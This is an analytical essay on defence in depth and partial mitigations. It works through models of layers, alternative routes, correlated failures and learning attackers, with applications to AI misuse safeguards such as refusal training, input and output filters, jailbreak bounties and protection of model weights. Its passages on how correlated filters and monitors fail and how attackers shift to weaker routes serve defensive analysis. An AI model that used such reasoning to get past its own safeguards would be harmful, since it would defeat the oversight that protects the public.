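# Defence in depth and partial mitigations: does closing one security gap reduce risk when others stay open?

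## The question and the ideas it rests on

Defence in depth means placing several barriers between an attacker and a target, so that the failure of one barrier does not mean a breach. A gap is a weakness that lets an attacker past, either a missing control or a flaw in an existing one. A partial mitigation closes some of a system's gaps and leaves others open. Most security work is partial because budgets run out, some flaws have no known repair, and others are in systems that belong to somebody else. People who propose closing a single gap therefore often meet the objection that it is pointless, because attackers can use the gaps that are still open.

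People in computer security have long talked about locking the door while the window is open. On a cryptography mailing list in August 2005, Perry Metzger wanted a name for the habit of fitting an expensive tamper-resistant lock to a door made of tissue paper. John Denker recalled a picture that Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, used to show of a cosy house whose fence was a single picket a mile high. Back (2005), in *locking door when window is open?*, thought the picket needed too much explaining and offered the version he usually heard, in which people fuss over the dead-bolt on the front door while the window beside it is open.

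The usual reply is that some security is better than none. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor makes a careful version of this argument against the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Every large system has vulnerabilities, so the saying implies that no system is secure and that effort is pointless. Gaynor argues that practitioners think more like economists. They ask what an attack would cost, what skill it takes and what the target is worth, and they consider themselves successful when an attack costs more than it would bring in.

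Neither remark is enough to decide whether a particular lock is worth buying. Security does come in degrees, as Gaynor holds, but by the same economic test the mile-high picket is worthless, because a burglar can walk round it with no extra effort. The objection depends on an unstated premise that the door and window are alternatives, either of which lets the burglar into the same rooms. If the open gap were a broken alarm instead of a window, nobody would call it foolish to lock the door.

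### Routes and layers

The answer depends on how the gaps are arranged. A route is one complete way for an attacker to reach the goal, and the attacker needs only one open route. A layer is one of several controls on the same route, and the attacker must get past all of them.

Suppose a burglar needs ten minutes to get through a house's front door and one minute to get through a ground-floor window. A better lock that raises the door's time to thirty minutes is a layer on only one route, so it doesn't slow a burglar who knows about both. A safe that takes twenty minutes to open is a layer on both routes, because every burglar has to open it to get the jewellery inside. It raises the time for the quickest theft from one minute to twenty-one. A safe that took twice as long to open would add another twenty minutes, even if the window stayed as weak as before.

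The window in this example is the weakest link, meaning the open route that is easiest for the attacker. In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman objects to the popular saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, because well-designed systems are not chains. His own house has locks on all doors and windows and a burglar alarm, and he says its security is that of the weakest lock combined with the alarm. The saying still holds for the locks, which guard alternative routes, but the alarm adds security because it covers all of them.

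Large sites have both layers and alternative routes. In *Weakest Link Security*, Schneier relays a story from an airport that refitted more than fifty doors over about a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so that each required a badge, a numeric code and a thumb scan. The three checks on each door are layers, and the doors are routes. Until the last door was refitted, an intruder with a stolen badge could look for one that still required only a badge. Such reasoning leads to the timing argument, the claim that closing a gap yields most of its benefit once the alternative routes are closed.

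An online AI service is built in much the same way. Its developer may use several misuse safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Input and output filters, usually separate models called classifiers, check what the user sends and what the model is about to return, and block what they recognise as dangerous. Account checks establish who a customer is and what that customer may use. Monitoring looks for signs of abuse, so that the company can close accounts or repair a filter. Protecting the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, keeps thieves from running a copy elsewhere. Other people operate controls outside the model, such as DNA manufacturers' checks on orders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers most of the developer's own measures, and also describes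 bounties for outsiders who find ways round the filters and contractors who search the dark web for such methods. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by stage into training, deployment and monitoring after release, and treats society's resilience as the outermost layer.

Consider somebody who wants technical help with a serious crime. The table sets out the main routes and the controls that stand on each.

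| Route | Controls on the route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account with an AI service | Account checks, input filter, refusal training, output filter, monitoring, outside controls |
| Account with an exemption from the filters | Vetting of the customer, refusal training, any monitoring, outside controls |
| Stolen copy of the weights | Protection of the weights, outside controls |
| Open-weight model | Whatever safe behaviour the developer trained in and the user cannot remove, outside controls |
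| No AI at all | Outside controls |

Anthropic grants the exemptions to customers it has vetted by hand, because some legitimate users, such as those in the life sciences, need answers that the filters would block. A better output filter strengthens only the first row. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's controls. If such a model can give the same help, the better filter may barely hinder someone who wants it. If none can, and the developer's own weights are well guarded, the same filter may reduce risk considerably. A control outside the model, like the safe in the house, covers every row where the crime requires the thing it checks.

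### Where defence in depth comes from

People use the phrase "defence in depth" for both arrangements, and have confused the two for as long as the phrase has been used in computing. The idea comes from the military. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), begins the NRC's *Defense in Depth* with the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of linked trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough. Those responsible for safety at Hanford, the plutonium works of the Manhattan Project, borrowed the language for their reactors. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and, as a last resort, a shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. Wellock dates the first use of the exact term to 1958, for plutonium extraction at Hanford.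 In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

By then the commission had already put the principle into a form that engineers could use. According to its 1957 study of large reactor accidents, even the destruction of a core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed. Drouin (2016) quotes that passage in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* and explains what the NRC requires of the equipment behind these defences. There should be more than one pump (redundancy). The pumps should have separate piping and stand in separate compartments (independence), and some should run on electric motors and others on steam (diversity). Independence and diversity guard against a common cause that makes several layers fail together. Since a reactor's physical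 barriers largely enclose one another, nuclear engineers could mostly think in layers.

A computer network has many more ways in. The US Joint Staff, in a brochure of February 2000, compared the defence of military networks to the medieval castle, which grew from a mound with a wooden fence into rings of walls, ditches and towers as the threats changed. The brochure sets two requirements. Successive barriers should differ in kind, because a method that defeats one may also defeat its copy, and every avenue of approach should be protected. The US National Security Agency gave these requirements separate names in *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper from 2000 or later. "Defense in Multiple Places" is needed because adversaries can attack from many points, and "Layered Defenses" puts several mechanisms between the adversary and the target. The paper includes a table much like the one above,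 which lists a first and second line of defence against each of five classes of attack.

Official usage has not stayed that clear. The *defense-in-depth* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, refers to "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization", which could mean barriers placed one behind another or side by side. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that even within the NRC, different authors had defined the term to suit the document they were writing. When someone defends a new control as defence in depth, it is worth checking whether it stands behind the existing controls or beside them.

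### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model. According to EBSCO, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, introduced it in 1990. It grew out of his work on accidents in the nuclear industry (The Eclectic Light Company, *Dead divers, security exploits, and Swiss cheese*, 2020) and spread to aviation and health care. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* divides the holes into active failures, which are errors and violations by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. The holes open and close, and harm follows only when holes in every slice line up.

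Safety researchers have disagreed about the Swiss cheese model. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, review the criticisms that it is simplistic and too general, and conclude that it remains relevant because it directs attention to the whole system. Applying it to security raises a different problem, because Reason built it for accidents. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the model draws attention "to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". Unlike a hazard in a hospital, an attacker looks for the holes. He can probe one slice until he finds a way through, remember it, and start on the next. He can also bypass all the slices, which a model with a single row of them does not represent.

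Bengio and colleagues use a Swiss cheese diagram to describe AI safeguards against both malfunction and misuse. The diagram fits malfunctions well. It also correctly shows that, against misuse, an imperfect filter behind an imperfect refusal can be better than either alone. But estimating the probability of misuse from it also requires knowing whether attackers can keep trying and whether they could reach their goal by another route.

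Layers of protection against intruders can also depend on one another even when they look separate. Fences and walls around a nuclear site detect or delay an intruder, but detection and delay are of little use unless guards respond. For that reason, *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* treats the barriers of a physical protection system as dependent on one another, whereas reactor safety aims for independent levels.

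In attacks as in accidents, the seriousness of a hole depends on the state of the other slices. The NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio keep running with two known safety problems, on the ground that an accident involving the impairment was unlikely or that a backup would probably limit the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* concludes that this reasoning would have been sound if either problem had existed alone.

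### Cost, displacement and the choice of baseline

Minutes at a window are one measure of the cost to attack, which is the money, time and skill an attacker needs for the easiest open route. Defenders can use this cost to put a number on Gaynor's economic view, but the number means little without some idea of who is attacking. A defence that Gaynor would call adequate against amateurs may be no obstacle to a state intelligence service, so defenders who misjudge their opponents can wrongly conclude that they are safe.

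Besides cost, we need to know what happens to the attacks that a measure stops. A burglar who meets a new lock may try the window, go to the neighbour's house, or give up burglary for fraud. Displacement is the share of blocked attacks that reappear by another route, at another target or in another form. If new locks stop 100 break-ins in a town and 40 of them reappear in one of these ways, displacement is 40 per cent and the locks have prevented 60 crimes. Taken literally, the open-window objection implies that displacement is close to 100 per cent, which we can check by studying how attackers behave. The effect of displacement also depends on whose losses we count. A householder may be content to send the burglar next door, but a measure against mass-casualty weapons achieves little if the same attack goes ahead with another company's model.

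AI developers face this problem when they decide what to compare their models with. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what other available systems and tools already make possible. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that the result depends on the baseline, which may be human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one. A capable model with poor safeguards can seem dangerous compared with the world of 2023 but nearly harmless compared with a rival that has no safeguards. When the baseline is a competitor's current model, the marginal-risk argument is the same as the open-window objection, because a safeguard on one model seems to prevent little harm if a rival model lacks it.

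Williams and colleagues use "absolute risk" in the ordinary sense, to mean the total risk. Anthropic gives the term a narrower meaning: the risk across the industry if every developer had the same models and practices as Anthropic. Under this definition, a developer can't excuse its own security gaps by pointing to gaps elsewhere, because every other developer is assumed to have the same ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company assessed both quantities in its February 2026 report and again in August. The two can differ because a developer can add little to present risk and still follow practices that would be dangerous if everyone adopted them.

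### What could settle the question

None of the available kinds of evidence measures the whole effect of closing one gap. Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions about the attacker or the arrangement of routes and layers, and they can expose a bad inference, but the assumptions have to come from elsewhere. Records of burglary and card fraud are closer to real behaviour, because researchers can count offences before and after a measure and check whether the offences moved elsewhere. But most of those offenders want money and try many times, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of someone planning a single catastrophic attack.

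The long record of software flaws, repairs and attacks can show whether repairs make attackers' work harder or only send them to the next flaw, but it includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. Controlled trials of AI misuse safeguards can measure how much time and skill it takes to get past a given layer. The participants are usually volunteers or paid testers, though, and a trial of one company's filters can't show how many criminals would have tried to get past them, or which other route they would have taken. Operating records from AI services and DNA manufacturers cover real users, but they are better at showing what the controls caught than what they missed. Where the feared event is very rare, a year without one is weak evidence that the controls work. Testing the rest of the objection requires comparisons with rival and open-weight models, to find out whether another route really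 is open and how much harder it is to use than the one that was closed.

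## Probability models of layers and alternative routes

The simplest models use probabilities instead of the minutes a burglar needs. They assume that each layer misses a fixed share of attacks and that each route works a fixed share of the time. Each arrangement of layers or routes then has its own short formula.

Suppose an attack has to pass several layers in a row, and the first misses it with probability m₁, the second with probability m₂, and so on. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the next neither more nor less likely, the attack gets past all n of them with probability

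m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Now suppose that there are n alternative routes, and that they work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. An attacker who tries them all fails only if every one of them fails. If the routes are independent, he succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Both formulas appear in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), which models a network where several detectors watch for intruders and any one can raise the alarm. An attack goes unnoticed only if all the detectors miss it, so their miss rates multiply. One drawback of adding layers is that false alarms become more common, because only one detector needs to be wrong. The second formula gives the combined false alarm rate. For example, five detectors that each flag 1 per cent of innocent traffic will together flag 4.9 per cent of it.

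In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the product rule to an insurance company's AI assistant, with miss rates they chose for illustration. The model itself lets through 40 per cent of one kind of attack typed in by a user, an input filter misses 30 per cent and an output filter 50 per cent, so 6 per cent get past all three. The same layers do much worse against an attack hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves. The model alone lets through 80 per cent of these, and the input filter, which has no access to the document, reduces that only to 76 per cent. A layer's miss rate therefore depends on the attack's route, and a filter that misses everything on one route can be treated as absent from it.

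### How much the next improvement is worth

If an attacker tries three independent routes that each work with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.999. Closing one route reduces this to 0.99, closing a second reduces it to 0.9, and closing the third reduces it to 0. The last closure therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success by 0.9, a hundred times the 0.009 reduction from the first, even though the routes are identical. If each route works with probability 0.1 instead, the chance of success falls from 0.271 to 0.19, then 0.1, then 0, so each closure reduces it by nearly the same amount.

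Layers behave in the opposite way. Suppose an attack that would otherwise certainly succeed faces one layer that misses 10 per cent of attacks, then a second and a third with the same miss rate. The table compares the three cases, with the gain from each step in brackets.

| | Closing routes that work 90% of the time | Closing routes that work 10% of the time | Adding layers that miss 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
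| Attacker's chance at the start | 0.999 | 0.271 | 1 |
| After the first step | 0.99 (0.009) | 0.19 (0.081) | 0.1 (0.9) |
| After the second step | 0.9 (0.09) | 0.1 (0.09) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| After the third step | 0 (0.9) | 0 (0.1) | 0.001 (0.009) |

In absolute terms, improving a layer reduces risk most when the other layers are weak, because more attacks are left for it to catch, whereas closing a route reduces risk most when the other routes are already closed. The order of work matters greatly only in the first column, where the gaps are wide. Even there, closing all three routes reduces risk by 0.999 in any order, and the first closure, though its own gain is small, is necessary for the large gain from the last.

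Birnbaum's 1969 measure from reliability engineering defines a component's importance by how much the system's reliability changes when the component's does. For a defender, alternative routes form a series system, in which every part has to hold, while layers form a parallel system, in which one part holding is enough. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) finds that in a series of three components, the least reliable one matters most. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) shows that in a parallel system, the most reliable one matters most.

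A cut of a given size in the attacker's chances therefore reduces risk most on the easiest route, but among layers it reduces risk most on the strongest layer. For example, two layers that miss 50 and 10 per cent of attacks together miss 5 per cent. Taking five percentage points off the weaker layer's miss rate lowers the total to 4.5 per cent, while taking five off the stronger layer's lowers it to 2.5 per cent. But those five points are half of what the stronger layer still misses, and will probably be harder to remove. Halving either layer's miss rate halves the total, so proportional cuts are equally effective on both.

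The preference for the widest route also weakens as the routes narrow. The philosopher Adam Elga discusses the same formula for a case in which humanity must survive several independent risks. In his example, reducing a risk that leaves an 80 per cent chance of survival does about 24 per cent more for overall survival than the competing intervention. He agrees that the difference is modest when every risk leaves a chance of survival above 90 per cent.

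Most real systems combine layers with alternative routes, like the house with a door, a window and a safe. A layer that covers every route multiplies the attacker's overall chance of success by the fraction of attacks it misses. If three independent routes each work with probability 0.9, the attacker's chance of success is 0.999. Adding a shared layer that misses half of all attacks reduces that chance to about 0.5, while completely closing two of the three routes reduces it only to 0.9.

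### Layers that fail together

Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks let 1 per cent through together, but only if they fail independently. If the second filter misses half of what the first one missed, 5 per cent get through. What matters is the second filter's miss rate on the attacks that beat the first, and those are likely to be the hard ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers in terms of ρ, the correlation between their misses:

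m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For the two filters, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 1, the second filter adds nothing. Below that, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it still helps if it blocks something the first one lets through. The example is close to one real measurement. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges of other agents' actions each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous ones, and that 5.2 per cent got past both, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

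The formula applies to two layers that receive the same input. Testers often attack each filter separately and note which harmful subjects got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that these tests don't show whether both filters would miss the same prompt, because two filters can fail on the same subject while each would have caught the prompt that got past the other. Layers in sequence add a complication, since one layer may change the input to the next.

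A correlation between two layers also doesn't describe a single failure that disables all of them. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, models this shared weakness separately. With probability γ, something happens that may make every layer miss, and otherwise the layers fail independently. The chance that they all miss is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose γ is 1 per cent and each layer misses 10 per cent. Two layers give a bound of 1.99 per cent, three give 1.10 per cent and four give 1.01 per cent. Further layers bring the bound closer to 1 per cent but never below it. A defender who has to guarantee a lower figure must reduce the shared weakness, because better filters can't bring the bound below 1 per cent. Eslamimehr treats this as the formal argument for layers that differ in vendor, training data and the kind of input they examine.

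Designers without measurements sometimes use a rule of thumb, which can mislead. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, acknowledges that three of its layers rely on a similar understanding of meaning and could fail together. It therefore estimates the combined miss rate by interpolating between the product of the layers' miss rates and the miss rate of the worst layer, using a "correlation factor" from 0 to 1. For our two filters, a factor of 0.5 gives 3.2 per cent, whereas a statistical correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 per cent. Using a measured correlation of 0.5 as the factor would therefore understate the risk by about two-fifths.

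Evidence from software suggests that building things separately does not make their failures independent. Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Combining five of the programs by majority vote achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible with independent failures.

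Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers shared failure among techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm of their own accord. That is a different problem from misuse, but the same reasoning applies to both. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so they are almost no guide to how safe the combination is.

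Dung and Mai therefore look for failure modes, the conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. Some affect only a narrow family of techniques, while general failure modes affect many dissimilar ones. They compare seven techniques against seven general failure modes and find considerable overlap, most of all among techniques that are easy to add to current training methods. They call the analysis exploratory, and we can't use it to calculate ρ or γ, because two techniques that could fail under the same condition may not fail on the same occasion.

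They often advise choosing a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the others, even if it fails more often by itself. This can let fewer attacks through. Suppose the first filter misses 10 per cent of attacks. If a second filter also misses 10 per cent overall, but misses half of the attacks that got past the first, 5 per cent get past both. If the second filter instead misses 30 per cent but fails independently of the first, only 3 per cent get past both.

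Dependence between routes has a different effect, and it makes the middle column of the table less reassuring. Suppose that one attacker in ten has the skill to get through all three routes and the other nine can't get through any. Each route still works 10 per cent of the time, but the overall chance of success is 10 per cent instead of 27, and it stays at 10 until the last route closes. Narrow gaps make the order of work unimportant only if success on each route is largely a matter of luck. If success depends on a skill that works on every route, all the benefit comes from the last closure, however narrow the gaps.

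### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, they combine in the same way as alternative routes, and the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a defence stops 99 per cent of tries, an attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries, and over a 99 per cent chance in 500.

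Halving the success rate per try to 0.5 per cent cuts the overall risk from 63 per cent to 39 per cent, a reduction of less than half. Cutting either the success rate or the number of tries to a tenth of its original value brings the risk to just under 10 per cent. A company that closes accounts after ten suspicious requests instead of a hundred therefore achieves about as much as it would with a filter that lets through a tenth as many attacks, provided the people behind the accounts can't easily open new ones.

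All this assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, which is often untrue. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that worms and botnets repeat one technique, so a target that withstands the first attempt will usually withstand them all. A success rate of 1 per cent could likewise mean that one attacker in a hundred knows a method that works on the first try, while the rest will fail however often they try. The average success rate across all attempts can't distinguish this case from one in which every attacker eventually gets through.

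### Layers against growing numbers of attackers

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted to know what would happen if AI made attacks on computer networks both numerous and original. His first model combines the formulas for layers and for repeated attempts. If each of n layers misses an attack with probability p, the chance L that at least one of N attempts gets past them all is

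L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

The model assumes that the layers fail independently, that attempts are independent, and that every layer has the same miss rate. The last assumption is cautious, because equal layers give the weakest protection for a given average miss rate. For example, a layer that misses nothing and a layer that misses everything have an average miss rate of 50 per cent, but together they stop every attempt.

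When a breach is unlikely, the number of attempts N that a defender can face is roughly L/pⁿ, where L is the accepted chance of a breach, p is the chance that a layer misses an attack, and n is the number of layers. Each added layer therefore lets the defender face 1/p times as many attempts at the same risk. Lohn starts from ten layers, five attempts and a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach, which implies poor layers that each miss 43 per cent of attacks. By his formula, a tenfold increase in attempts requires about 2.7 more layers, and seventeen more would hold the risk steady if the five attempts became five million. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number of layers can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks. The increase needed depends on the quality of the layers. Each tenfold rise in attempts takes one extra layer if the layers miss 10 per cent of attacks, and about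 22 if they miss 90 per cent.

That conclusion depends on the layers failing independently. A rare weakness that all the layers share can decide the result when there are many attackers, even if it would hardly matter with a few. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting such a weakness, the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts gets through is about 63 per cent, however many layers with the same weakness the defender adds.

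In Lohn's second model, each layer only delays the intruder while the defenders look for him, and none has to stop him. He gets through n layers unnoticed with probability e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time each layer takes to overcome. If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ doesn't change, although a faster attacker can fit in more attempts. Adding layers has the same kind of effect as in the first model. When λτ is 1, about twenty layers keep the risk at 0.1 per cent against millions of attacks, and not many more are needed against trillions.

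The third model lets attackers learn, which changes the results far more. Once an attacker has found a way past the first layer, he keeps using it and works on the second. With n layers that each miss a fraction p of attempts, he fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before getting through, so each new layer adds to the expected number of failures instead of multiplying it. Against five layers that each miss 10 per cent of attempts, he can expect about 45 failures. An attacker who learned nothing would need 100,000 attempts on average.

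Layers are useful against such an attacker mainly because each failure is a chance to catch him. In Lohn's example there are 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defenders have a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. The probability that anyone gets through is just under 5 per cent. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts per layer or the detection rate reduces it to about one in a hundred million. But if the detection rate were 1 per cent instead of 5, a breach would be practically certain under the same formula.

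When defenders catch an attacker, they repair everything he broke. The model assumes that these repairs don't stop other attackers who had found the same flaw, so it may overestimate the danger. It also assumes that attackers keep their discoveries to themselves for fear that defenders are listening. If someone publishes a working method, the model underestimates the danger, because later attackers can avoid the failures that would have exposed them.

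In these models, the attacker doesn't choose between routes. He tries every route or attempts the same layers repeatedly, and closing one route doesn't change his chances on the others. A real attacker can compare the routes first and put all his effort into the easiest. If he has time for only one attempt and three equally good routes, closing one of them doesn't change his chance of success, although the formula gives a reduction in that chance of 0.009 when the routes are wide and 0.081 when they are narrow.

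## Models of attackers who choose, and the timing argument

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010) summarises Böhme and Moore's 2009 workshop model, in which the attacker takes the cheapest route. They took the pattern from cases such as British payment cards, where banks fixed one weakness and fraudsters moved to the next. Each repair leaves another route as the weakest link, and the defender has to decide how many routes to close before anyone attacks them.

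### The iterated weakest link

All amounts in their example are in thousands of dollars. The defender owns an asset worth 1,000, which earns 50 per round and can be attacked by 25 routes. The cheapest route costs the attacker 15 to use, the next costs 16, and so on up to 39. A successful attack costs the defender 25, and the figures are consistent with the attacker gaining the same amount. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest open route, unless the attack would cost more than it brings in. Each defence closes one route completely and costs 1 per round. Every pair of defences in place adds 0.1 to the total, so ten defences cost 14.5 per round and eleven cost 16.5.

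With no defences, the defender loses 25 to an attack each round and keeps 25. If he closes the cheapest route, the attacker pays 16 instead of 15 but still profits, and the defender keeps 24. Each further defence leaves the defender with less, until at the tenth he keeps 10.5 and the attacker only breaks even but still attacks. The eleventh defence closes the last route worth using, so attacks stop and the defender keeps 33.5.

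The eleventh defence costs 2 and saves 25, while each of the ten before it left the defender worse off. A defender who can afford only ten should therefore buy none, which is a numerical example of the open-window objection. But the eleventh defence would have been as useless as the others if the defender had bought it first, because here too the benefit comes only from having the complete set.

Defenders rarely know what each attack would cost the attacker. Böhme and Moore therefore let the true costs vary around the expected ones with a standard deviation σ. They assume that the attacker knows the true costs but the defender knows only the expected ones. At σ = 1, the twelfth route has an expected cost of 26 but a 16 per cent chance of being cheap enough to use. They compare a defender who must choose defences once with one who can add them after each attack.

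| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision: best number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One decision: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated decisions: best number to start with | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Repeated decisions: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

The defender who decides once responds to a little uncertainty by buying an extra defence, his twelfth, which reduces the chance that a usable route remains from 18 per cent to 2.4 per cent. At σ = 4 he buys none, because even fifteen defences would leave a 24 per cent chance of attack and a return of less than 19, compared with 25 for doing nothing.

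When σ is 1, the defender who can buy again later starts by defending only the first nine routes, each of which is at least 97 per cent likely to be worth attacking. An attack costs him 25, but he learns from it which route was weakest and can close that route in the next round. A defence on a route that nobody would have used costs him money in every round, so he waits for attacks before deciding which other routes to defend. He suffers more attacks than the defender who bought twelve defences, but his return on security spending is 52.8 per cent instead of 31.2.

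The σ = 4 column is the most relevant to partial mitigation. A defender who decides only once buys no defences, while one who can buy more later starts with seven, even though he expects some usable routes to stay open. Those first defences are worth buying because he can add the missing ones once he learns which they are.

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a defender who starts with no knowledge of the system and shifts his budget towards whatever attackers have used. They proved that, over enough rounds, the attacker's average profit approaches what he would make against the best fixed defence planned with full knowledge. They give two sufficient conditions: no single attack is catastrophic, and the defender can move his budget without penalty. An AI developer worried about a mass-casualty weapon can't rely on the first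 condition.

In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender also closes a newly revealed route by the next round. If a defence took three rounds to install, the same attack could succeed three times, causing losses of 75 instead of 25. They add that their model leaves out the public costs of insecurity, so a delay that is rational for a company may still be bad for everyone else.

Real defences often make a route more expensive without closing it, and Barth and colleagues model that case too. In their model, a step costs the attacker more if the defender has spent more on it, and less if it is hard to defend. When only one target is worth attacking, the defender should find the easiest set of steps to defend that includes at least one step on every route. The best plan is to spend the whole budget on that set so that each step in it costs the attacker the same. If a house has two doors and the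 second is twice as hard to secure, a budget of 12 should be split into 4 for the first and 8 for the second, so that using either door costs the attacker 4. If all 12 went to the first door, the attacker could use the second at no cost. In this model it is better to strengthen both doors together than to finish one before starting on the other.

### Attackers with different budgets

The first ten defences in Böhme and Moore's example achieve nothing because the only attacker can afford any of the routes. Each defence raises his costs, but he has no reason to stop until the eleventh. If there were many attackers with different budgets, the same rise in costs could stop some of them.

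Suppose there are 100 attackers and three routes to a target, which cost $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. Sixty attackers can afford only the first route, thirty can afford the first two, and ten can afford all three. The table shows how many can still reach the target.

| Routes closed | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Cheapest | 40 |
| Middle | 100 |
| Most expensive | 100 |
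| Cheapest and middle | 10 |
| Cheapest and most expensive | 40 |
| Middle and most expensive | 100 |
| All three | 0 |

Closing the cheapest route stops 60 attackers, even though two others stay open. The remaining 40 switch to the middle route, so displacement is 40 per cent instead of the 100 per cent assumed in the open-window objection. Closing the middle route alone stops nobody, because everyone who could use it can also use the cheaper one. If the cheapest route is already closed, closing the middle route stops 30 more.

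If the defender closes the middle route first, the closure of the cheapest then stops 90 attackers at once. Either order leaves ten.

The figures are invented, but differences of this kind matter to AI developers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judges that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its models' weights, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that judgment. Better protection of the weights would therefore do little to stop an amateur who can find a universal jailbreak (a reusable way round a model's safeguards) on the internet. Filters might do little to stop a state-backed group.

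Prices on these routes are hard to establish. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and it watches for signs that such methods are worth more elsewhere. The bounty gives a rough idea of what a finder might want from another buyer. But a skilled attacker might spend less finding a method themselves, and an unskilled one with $45,000 might not find a seller.

*Defense in Depth*, a 2019 paper on barriers and delay, notes that a mix of defences that suits companies facing many low-skill attackers might not suit armed forces and critical infrastructure, which may face only a few highly skilled ones. In the three-route example, a defender whose attackers were all among the richest ten would gain nothing until it had closed all three routes, as in Böhme and Moore's model.

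Thieves may also give up when an attack no longer pays, even if they could afford it. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculate what a newly found flaw in widely used software is worth to a thief who robs one organisation after another until somebody discovers and repairs it:

(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) ÷ chance that the flaw is discovered

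Suppose each theft has an 80 per cent chance of yielding $10,000, a 1 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to $100,000, and a 10 per cent chance of revealing the thief's method. The flaw is then worth $70,000 to him. Doubling the chance of discovery halves that to $35,000. Halving his success rate reduces it to $30,000, because the expected punishment per theft stays the same. If finding such a flaw costs $50,000, either measure would deter him, although neither closes the route. Schechter and Smith note that this reasoning applies to thieves but not to terrorists, who may accept a financial loss. For terrorists, money and skills are better guides than profit.

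Attackers who do switch targets may cause less harm. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) models an attacker who always chooses the targets where an attack would do the most damage. A modest defence helped a great deal when one target was worth far more than the rest, and less when no single target stood out. Counting displaced attacks can therefore overstate how much harm is displaced.

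### The timing argument

In the three-route example, the middle route is worth closing only once the cheapest has closed. The timing argument uses this to advise when to do the work, but people can draw two conclusions from it. One is to leave this gap for later, because closing it now would achieve nothing. The other is to start now, because closing a gap takes time and this one should be closed when the others are.

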